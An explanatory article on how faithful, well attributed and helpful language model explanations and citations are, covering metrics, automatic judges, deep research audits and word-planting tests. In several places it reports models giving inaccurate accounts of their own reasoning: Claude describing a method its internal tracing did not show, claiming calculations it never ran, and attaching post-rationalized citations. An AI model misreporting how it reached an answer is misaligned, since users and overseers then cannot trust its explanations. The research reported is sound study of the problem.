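# Faithfulness, attribution and user-rated helpfulness of language model explanations

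## What makes an explanation faithful, well attributed or helpful?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually give reasons, working or citations with their answers. Any text offered as the grounds for an answer is an explanation. Research on how to explain AI systems is older than chatbots. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes its original problem as one of translation: engineers had narrow systems that worked reliably but were opaque to their users. Language models, by contrast, produce a readable account of almost anything on request, with no guarantee that the answer is right or that the account accurately describes the model. People often judge these accounts by how helpful they seem, so it matters whether the ones that seem helpful are also accurate. "Accurate"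 can mean several different things here.

### One reply, five properties

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model answers from them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages from Wikipedia and asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered that Heath Ledger does and cited the first passage, which comes from the article on Ledger and mentions the part. Suppose the model had also given a reason, "The first passage names Ledger in this role."

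Five things might be true of that short reply. The answer might be correct. The cited passage might support the sentence it is attached to (citation support). The model might have relied on that passage when it produced the sentence (citation faithfulness). The stated reason might describe what actually produced the answer (faithfulness of the reason). Finally, a reader might find the reply helpful.

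None of the five properties guarantees any of the others. The examples in the table all use the same question but differ in how the reply was produced. Those histories are invented, and the last column is a guess at how a casual reader would react.

| How the reply came about | Answer correct | Source supports it | Model used the source | Stated reason drove the answer | Reader finds it helpful |
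|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model took Ledger's name from the article and said so | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model produced the name from its training, then cited the article because it matched | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The model produced the name from its training, admitted this, and attached the article anyway | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model took the name from the article but gave the film's credits as its reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
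| The model copied "Jack Nicholson" from a page that contains an error, and said so | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model misread a passage on the 1989 film, in which Nicholson played the Joker, and named that passage as its reason | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the reader opens the source |
| The model took Ledger's name from the article and reported this in a page of technical detail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

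Given the page with the error, the model answers wrongly but explains its answer faithfully, because it did get Nicholson's name from where it said. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. Such an explanation is useful because it leads a person to the page that needs correcting.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term post-rationalization for the opposite case, in which the model already has an answer and then finds a passage to support it. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The reply would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or recalled it from training and then matched the word to the document.

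Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which was also among the five passages, and ran the question again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger article was still there. The same manipulation moved the citation for 14% of the cited sentences in the question set this example comes from, and for 3% in a set built from web pages. This shows that matching words can be enough to get a passage cited, though it doesn't establish where the model got Ledger's name.

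Attribution links a statement to the source it is supposed to rest on. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. Corroborative attribution compares the content of the statement with the content of the source, regardless of which model wrote the statement. Contributive attribution concerns what caused the model to write it. For a training document, the test is what the model would have written had it trained without that document. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the causal idea to documents in the prompt and gives a good reason for wanting both kinds of attribution. When a model misreads a fact and writes something false, a search for causes finds the misread fact, even though a search for supporting sources may find none.

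Wallat and colleagues combine the two relations, calling a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. If citation faithfulness instead means only the causal condition, a citation can be faithful even when the model misread the passage and wrote something it does not support.

A model can also give a right answer and then explain it with reasoning it didn't use. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced Claude's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a valid way to add but not what the tracing found. By Anthropic's account, the tracing captures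 only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, so it is better evidence for the pathways it found than for the absence of others.

### The explanations users see

A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after an answer exists, with that answer in its input. A user may ask for it, or the product may request it automatically for the user. It is a self-explanation if the model is explaining its own answer, but a different model can also write it. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 solved exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and DeepSeek V3 wrote the post-hoc explanations. One version argued only that the answer was right, while a two-sided version gave arguments for and against it.

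In a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, a model writes out steps, tries approaches and checks intermediate results before answering. This text becomes part of the input for the final answer, so unlike a post-hoc explanation, it can affect that answer. Whether it does varies from case to case. When Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal activity corresponding to the square root of 64, as the written steps would suggest. When Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of it. When the prompt contained a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there.

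Most users of commercial systems never see the trace itself, though they may see a summary of it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and many models, including the recent ones, don't return even that by default. OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning and offers summaries to developers who request them, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement. A summary can misrepresent the trace, which can itself misrepresent the model's computation. OpenAI's documentation gives a sample summary and answer for a question about the capital of France. The summary mentions the city's history, art and culture, and possibly adding "just a hint of that charm", but the answer is one plain sentence naming Paris. A reader cannot tell from these two texts whether the trace contained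 anything about charm, let alone whether that affected the answer.

Inline citations that look alike can come from different procedures, which Wallat and colleagues sort by the order of their steps. In generate-then-retrieve, the model writes an answer without documents, and a later step searches for evidence to attach. In retrieve-then-generate, the model sees documents first, but a separate second search may still supply the citations. Wallat and colleagues call both unfaithful by design, because the attached source is not a record of what went into the sentence. In the third procedure, the model cites its documents as it writes. Those citations may reflect what the model used, but the procedure does not ensure this.

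Researchers also use what Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls highlight explanations, which mark the words in the input that mattered most to the output. Chatbots seldom display them. One way to identify these words is to delete or mask words one at a time and measure how the output changes. A language model can also generate a list of important input words without any such experiment. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) counts these lists as self-explanations.

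### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg point to a method common at the time, in which engineers trained a separate component on human-written explanations and used it to explain a model's decisions. This training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its decision.

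They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation is arguably worse for the judge than a clumsy one, because the judge believes it gives the model's actual reasons and acts on it.

A judge cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. A reader's judgment of the text measures plausibility, even when the reader is an expert. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. But the doctor has found a mistake about medicine. The model may have made the same mistake in reaching its diagnosis, in which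 case the flawed explanation is faithful.

Agarwal and colleagues reproduce a case in which a model had to decide whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. The model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football and that a player of Silva's skill could well take one. When the experimenters swapped the labels, the model chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throws. Each explanation seems reasonable on its own. Only by comparing them can a reader see that the order of the options probably influenced the choice, a factor that appears in neither explanation. Judging whether an explanation is faithful therefore requires evidence beyond its text, which researchers can get by changing the input and observing the output or by looking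 inside the model.

A reader can catch a few crude failures of faithfulness, such as a reasoning trace that supports one option followed by an answer that gives another. Finding no such failures is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Explanations can be faithful to different degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happened in the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the explanation and the model diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for a graded notion of faithfulness, under which an explanation method might be faithful enough for one task or range of inputs but not for another.

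### Helpful by whose account, and for what?

"Helpful", like "accurate", covers more than one property. Rated helpfulness is what users report, either as a score or as a choice between two responses. Sometimes a language model, called a model judge, does the scoring in place of users. Demonstrated usefulness is a measured improvement in what users can do with the explanation. Palod and colleagues measured both in the same people. Each participant saw eight exam problems, each with an AI answer, judged whether each answer was correct, and separately rated how helpful the explanation was. Four of the answers were right and four wrong. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation of the problem but mostly could not solve it themselves, so they had some use for the explanation.

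Palod and colleagues use the judgements to calculate false trust, the share of wrong answers among those a user accepts as correct. Someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%. This figure needs to be read alongside other measures, because a user who accepts almost nothing can have low false trust while rejecting many correct answers.

Evidence that an explanation helps users is more reliable than a high rating, but neither shows that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers. Yet every highlight misrepresents what mattered to the model's answer.

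Much of the disagreement about what makes a good explanation goes away once it is clear what is being explained. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the value of 5!. The helpful reply is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, which explains the subject matter. A faithful explanation of the model's behaviour might be that it had memorized the result. That doesn't help the student, but someone auditing the model would want to know it, perhaps to predict how the model will do on 50!. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an observer who has read the explanation can predict the model's outputs on related inputs.

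Carrying the 1 is likewise a sound explanation of how to add but a poor explanation of how Claude adds. A user who rates it as helpful may be right that it explains addition well.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to be judged by whether people can act on them. They hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but also that self-explanations are best treated as arguments for a person to weigh, whose value does not lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. Both claims can be right if they concern different decisions. A person can judge an argument about the subject on its merits, regardless of who or what produced it. When the decision is whether to rely on the model's own output, it also matters whether the explanation is faithful. In a hypothetical case from Agarwal and colleagues, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and explains that it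 relied on white blood cell count and serotonin level, when it actually relied on the day of the week of the appointment. The physician can confirm that the stated factors make medical sense and still have no reason to believe the prediction.

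## How is it checked that a cited source supports a claim?

Checking whether a cited source supports a claim only requires comparing two texts, so anyone who has the response and its sources can do it without access to the model. The usual procedure is to split the response into statements, decide which ones need a source, collect the citations for each, and judge whether those sources support it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) set out this procedure for an audit of four search engines that answer in prose. Later studies vary the details, and the same response can score quite differently under different versions.

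### From a response to a list of claims

Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement, which is simple, but a sentence can make several claims. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small fact-checking models, gives an example from an interview about airlines. In the generated summary, some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather but rejects the one about labor. The summary sentence makes four smaller claims, and a judge reading for the gist could easily miss that the interview doesn't support the one about experts disagreeing on weather.

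Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because generated statements may be wrong and what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They exempt little besides questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a way to train research agents, and its judge prompt also exempts transitions and summaries of claims already cited. A sentence that needs a citation and has none scores zero, so requiring citations for more sentences lowers the score.

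It can also be unclear which sentences a citation covers. A marker at the end of a paragraph might apply to the whole paragraph or only to its last sentence. Liu and colleagues count a citation only for the sentence that contains it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, count it for that sentence and all the uncited sentences before it in the passage.

### The "according to" test

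To judge whether a source supports a statement, Liu and colleagues use a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source.

The main example is a conversation about George Harrison. The system has named his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and the user asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old." The judge can't check that sentence by itself, so they first use the conversation to complete it as "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released." The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. It doesn't mention his age, but a reader can work it out from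 the dates, so the statement counts as supported.

How much a reader may infer from the source is a matter of judgement. In another of their examples, the source lists the running times of three films, and the statement gives the total running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

Rashkin and colleagues first showed annotators a response without its source and asked whether they could understand it, since people who can see the source tend to fill in gaps. The annotators then saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the response. A response failed if it changed even a slight detail or left out important context. Five people judged each item, and the majority decided.

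### Recall and precision

Liu and colleagues turn these judgements into two scores. Citation recall measures how many of the statements have adequate support:

*Citation recall = statements that their citations, taken together, fully support ÷ statements that need a source*

Citation precision measures how many of the citations contribute support:

*Citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N*

N is the number of citations in the response, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that partly support their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together but none does so alone. This rule avoids penalizing a system for combining sources.

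Suppose an answer about cycling, a subject borrowed from Liu and colleagues, has three sentences. The first is "Cycling strengthens the heart and lowers cholesterol." It cites source A, which covers only the heart, and source B, which covers only cholesterol. The second is "Cycling to work is cheaper than driving." It cites source C, which supports it, and source D, which is about something else. The third, "Cyclists live longer," has no citation.

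The citations fully support two of the three sentences, so recall is 67%. C counts towards F, while A and B count towards P. D counts towards neither, so three of the four citations count and precision is 75%. If the system dropped B, A would no longer count, and both scores would fall to 33%.

The table shows how a system could raise either score at the other's expense. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low whenever either is low.

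| Version of the answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 2/3 = 67% | 3/4 = 75% | 71% |
| Ten sources added to the sentence on lifespan, one of which fully supports it and nine of which are irrelevant | 3/3 = 100% | 4/14 = 29% | 44% |
| Every citation removed except C | 1/3 = 33% | 1/1 = 100% | 50% |

A system can also score well on both measures without being very useful. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* that copying the top search result and citing it earns almost perfect citation scores. Their benchmark, ALCE, therefore also scores fluency and correctness.

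Other studies define precision and recall differently, so percentages from two papers are comparable only if their definitions match. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give half credit for partial support and judge only the first citation in each sentence. Under their rules the cycling answer has a recall of 50%, because nobody reads source B. In *DEEPRUBRIC*'s precision prompt, a source counts even if it supports only some key points of the statement. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, compares the cited papers with those that human authors cited on the same topic, so precision and recall there do not measure support.

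### How well do automatic judges do?

Reading every source takes people a long time, so most studies automate the judgement. ALCE, a benchmark by Gao and colleagues, uses an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. To measure recall, ALCE joins the passages that a sentence cites and uses the model to check whether they imply the sentence. To measure precision, it rejects a citation if the cited passage does not imply the sentence by itself and the other cited passages still imply the sentence without it.

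Gao and colleagues compared these scores with human judgements using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Agreement was lower for precision partly because the entailment model has no category for partial support.

The automatic scores also became less trustworthy when they were used to choose the answer. For one set of factual questions, Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. Automatic recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by people rose only about half as much, from 74.7% to 79.3%.

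*MiniCheck* trains small models to check claims more cheaply than GPT-4. The training data pairs documents in which two separate sentences jointly support a fact with versions that lack one of the two, so the models have to learn to combine evidence. On ten sets of human-labelled claims, the best model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 50% for guessing. On answers to questions written by experts, both models reached only about 59%. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

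In the *MiniCheck* experiments, splitting sentences into single facts, as one might do with the airline summary, raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and lowered the small model's by 1.4, while requiring two to four times as many checks. Combining sources is a separate difficulty because *MiniCheck* accepts a sentence only if one document supports all of it. The sentence on cycling and health would therefore fail unless someone joined A and B first. ALCE does join sources, but the combined text can be too long for the entailment model to read, as *ALiiCE* (2024) shows. *ALiiCE* also describes a sentence with two claims that cites one source for both and another for only the second. ALCE treats the latter source as redundant, though citing it is reasonable.

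Larger language models can judge support directly from a prompt. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human assessors on answers from 45 systems to 36 questions, using grades of full, partial and no support. When the assessors worked independently, their grades matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time, and GPT-4o's tended to be higher. Agreement rose to 72% when assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first, though some of that rise may come from assessors deferring to GPT-4o.

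Human assessors also make mistakes. Another person re-read 537 of the cases in which GPT-4o and the original assessor had disagreed, and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others seem to have relied on what they already knew. Because only disagreements were re-read, this check could not find errors that GPT-4o and the assessors shared.

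Despite the disagreements over single sentences, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79. Automatic judges are therefore better suited to comparing systems than to deciding whether a particular citation is good. Chaganti's results also support this. Two automatic judges each found support for about half of 9,226 claims, but they agreed on only 75% of the individual claims. Raising the cut-off for the main judge's probability score from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the share of supported claims in one set of reports from 67% to 49%. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports separate error rates for supported and unsupported claims, because overall accuracy depends on the proportion of each.

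Newer checkers do well on clear errors. *AtomCite* (2026) checks citations to particular pages of long documents, and it detected at least 97% of the errors that two human annotators both confirmed. Every error it missed was a case of partial support. The figure excludes cases where the annotators disagreed about whether there was an error, which were probably the hardest.

In legal text, *GANDR* (2026) flagged 87.5% of the claims that law-trained annotators questioned, and the annotators agreed with 80% of its flags. Flagged claims made up three-quarters of the sample, so the tool probably misses a larger share of problems in ordinary text. It also has known difficulty with claims of absence, such as a model's statement that no court has ruled on a question, because there may be no passage to cite.

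### Audits of deep research agents

A deep research agent searches the web many times, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models in this role on 130 research questions. A program that used no language model extracted each claim and its citation from the reports and fetched the cited page. The audit then scored whether the link worked, whether the page was relevant to the claim, and whether it supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates. A model judge scored relevance and factual support, and the researchers calibrated the factual judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions.

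| Model | Questions answered with valid citations | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
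| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

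Every model scored lowest on factual support. GPT-5.4 came second on relevance but tenth on factual support, so a cited page's being on topic is weak evidence that it supports the claim. The last column does not show what share of claims are true, because a page that omits a fact scores the same as one that contradicts it.

Onweller and colleagues also limited two of the models to different numbers of tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions. The table gives the share of citations whose page supported the facts.

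| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The fall averaged 42 percentage points, with 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which the models keep finding suitable pages but combine their contents less accurately.

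The scoring method may account for part of it. The judge compares each claim with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines two sources can fail against both, as the sentence on cycling and health probably would. Applying a citation to all the uncited sentences before it can also produce unfair failures, because the page may not have been cited for those sentences. Reports based on more searches may well contain more sentences that combine sources, which would lower the score even if the reports were just as accurate.

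A low score on the finished report does not tell a developer what went wrong. Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers extract or summarize web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, look for the step at which a citation error enters by comparing each agent's output with the input that agent received. For each sentence, a model judge works through these checks:

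1. It collects every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If those passages do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that carried no citation. If the remaining ones no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
3. It looks at the citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output. If there are some, but the passages they belong to do not cover the whole sentence, the citations are insufficient.

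The method traces an error by starting with a sentence in the final report that its citations don't support and checking the agent that wrote it. If that agent made no mistake, the method checks the agent that supplied the supporting passages, and continues back until it finds an error or reaches the original web page. It uses saved copies of the retrieved pages, which avoids problems with paywalls and later changes to the pages. Four graduate students labelled 50 sentences for comparison, and the method's label matched their final decision for 76% of them, with a kappa of 0.62.

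Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, whose model is much smaller than the strongest models in the other two. The method traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31% of all of AI-Q's errors were hallucinations, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of errors were hallucinations, typically a precise statistic attached to a source that doesn't contain it.

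AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of the sentences sampled from its output, and the researcher agents made mistakes in 71% of theirs. Most errors in the report are still traced to the orchestrator, partly because much of what the researchers write never reaches the report, and partly because the tracing works backward and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops a citation, only the orchestrator's mistake is counted.

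Based on this diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues tested two repairs to AI-Q separately on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of the researchers' notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling it not to use information without a citation raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The quality of the reports hardly changed. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the recall gains of about five points are uncertain.

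### What a perfect score leaves open

A response with perfect recall and precision can still be wrong, because the "according to" test doesn't check whether the source is correct. Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to separate measures. The page that wrongly named Jack Nicholson would support a sentence repeating its mistake. A report can also draw on the wrong part of the literature. When Chaganti's small agent chose its own sources and was given the most text from each, the sources supported 58% of its cited claims, but it cited only 40% of the papers on the human authors' lists. When Chaganti deleted unsupported claims from shorter reports, the share of supported claims rose from 44% to 69%, but the share of listed papers cited fell from 39% to 27%.

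A perfect score also doesn't show that the model used its sources. In one system tested in the ALCE experiments, ChatGPT answered from memory and a search program attached passages afterwards. Citation recall on the factual questions was still 26.7%.

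## Did the model use the source it cites?

A model can recall from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attach a citation to that answer. This post-rationalized citation can look exactly like a faithful one. In the example by Wallat and colleagues, the model has a second document, about Berlin's nightlife. A model that only looks for the word "Berlin" might cite that one too, but a support check would catch the mistake.

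A citation is faithful only if the statement depends on the cited passage. Wallat and colleagues derive two testable consequences from this. If the relevant information in the cited passage changes, the model should write something different or get its answer from somewhere else, such as another document or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant text to the documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

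### Planting words in another passage

Their experiment adds irrelevant text. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words from one of the model's statements onto the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The experimenter checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for that statement.

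The passage that supports the statement stays in the prompt throughout. The copied words are too few to support the statement, so the citation should not change if it recorded where the model found its answer.

Wallat and colleagues ran this test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They counted only the new answers that repeated the original statement. The model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it had considered the passage relevant but not cited it, in 55% when it had already cited the passage for something else, and in 12% when the passage was a random one.

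Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. From each sentence they copied the four consecutive words with the most letters, such as "Heath Ledger plays the" for the question about the Joker. After the second run, they found the sentence that best matched the original one and checked whether it cited the altered passage. In their main version, they altered a passage that was among the five in the prompt but not cited in the answer.

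The 14% rate of moved citations came from Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions that includes the one about the Joker, and the 3% rate came from RAGTruth, which uses web pages. On two other sets built on Wikipedia, the citation moved for 9.1% of claims in QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers, and 14.8% in HAGRID. These rates are hard to compare with the 57% for Command R+ because the models, prompts and counting rules all differed. Khan and Bhuyan kept the answers that did not repeat the original statement, which lowers the rate.

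### Running the test without the planted words

The model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each run with one that lacks the planted words:

*Effect of planting = share of claims citing the altered passage with the planted words − share citing it without them*

In the main version, the second term is zero by design. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model would give its original answer again because it always picked its most probable next word. The experimenters chose a passage that this answer did not cite, so the 14.0% on Natural Questions is entirely an effect of planting the words.

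Another version replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question before planting the words. This version needed new control runs, because a model might cite the replacement passage even without the planted words. That happened in 17 of 7,625 cases across all the models and question sets. With the planted words, Qwen cited the replacement passage for 2% to 11% of claims, depending on the question set.

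The control matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage for a different sentence. Suppose an answer cites one passage for Ledger's role and another for the film's director. If the experimenter copies words about Ledger into the passage on the director, the new answer will probably still cite that passage for the director. Across the four question sets, the altered passage was cited somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because Khan and Bhuyan had selected passages that the answer cited. Planting the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points, so the high rates result from how the passages were selected.

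When they counted only citations for the sentence whose words they had copied, planting did have an effect of 11 to 20 points. Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate, which was 10.6 points. Wallat and colleagues also looked at citations for the copied statement, which should limit the problem in their figure of 55%, but they ran no control to show how much of it remains.

### Rewarding correct answers

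Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to find correct answers also improves its citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other groups had trained from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. During training, a program compared each agent's final answer with a reference answer and rewarded a match. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search, but no agent was rewarded for citing the passage it used.

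The table gives the share of claims whose citation moved in the main version of the test.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent did detectably better than the base model on any question set. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but it could easily have missed one of two or three points. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the base model (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). R-Search also had the worst rate on three of the four sets and the second worst on QAMPARI, though its disadvantage was less consistent under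 other ways of counting.

These agents learned to run their own searches, but the test gave them five fixed passages and didn't let them search further. This made the comparison of citations fair but the task unfamiliar. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so their citation rates are based on somewhat different questions. The result does not rule out a benefit when agents choose their own sources.

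Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to the reward, penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would probably teach a model to ignore stray fragments. Whether it would also make the model cite what it used depends on how much we can learn about the original citation from the one that moved.

### What a moved citation shows

The prompt told the models to answer using only the numbered passages. After planting, the altered passage contains part of the answer's wording, so citing it could be a clumsy attempt to follow that instruction. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. The explanation is weak in the Ledger case, because the planted fragment ends before the role is named and the article on Ledger is still available.

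A larger problem is that a changed citation in the edited run doesn't show that the original citation was wrong. Suppose the model read Ledger's name in the article, then chose its citation by looking for a passage with similar words. Its original citation would name the passage it had used, but planted text could still change the citation. A model that recalled the name from training and chose its citation the same way would produce the same citations. A citation that depends on wording is therefore poor evidence of where the answer came from, even when it names the right passage.

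Even if a citation stays the same when a fragment is planted elsewhere, the model may not have used the cited passage. It could recall that Berlin is the capital, look for a document that says so in full, and ignore the fragment. So the 14% is not an estimate of the share of citations that name unused passages, which could be higher or lower.

Evidence from inside a model makes it plausible that answering and citing are partly separate. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

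For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question strongly influenced the citation. It seemed to signal that the same name had appeared in the document. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive factors, although one would expect it to be if the citation depended on how the model got the answer. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run in parallel to answering and rely on matching names, but they did not trace how the model produced its answers, and they looked for the mechanism in one small model with one document at a time.

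Citations can also shift between two sources that both support the statement. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded the web searches of an agent running on GPT-5.4 and found 113 pairs of documents in which both supported the same fact. They rewrote one document in each pair, either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, and had the model answer again from the otherwise unchanged search record. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer, while the total number of citations did not rise. The results were too uncertain to show whether structure affected the document's chance of being cited at all.

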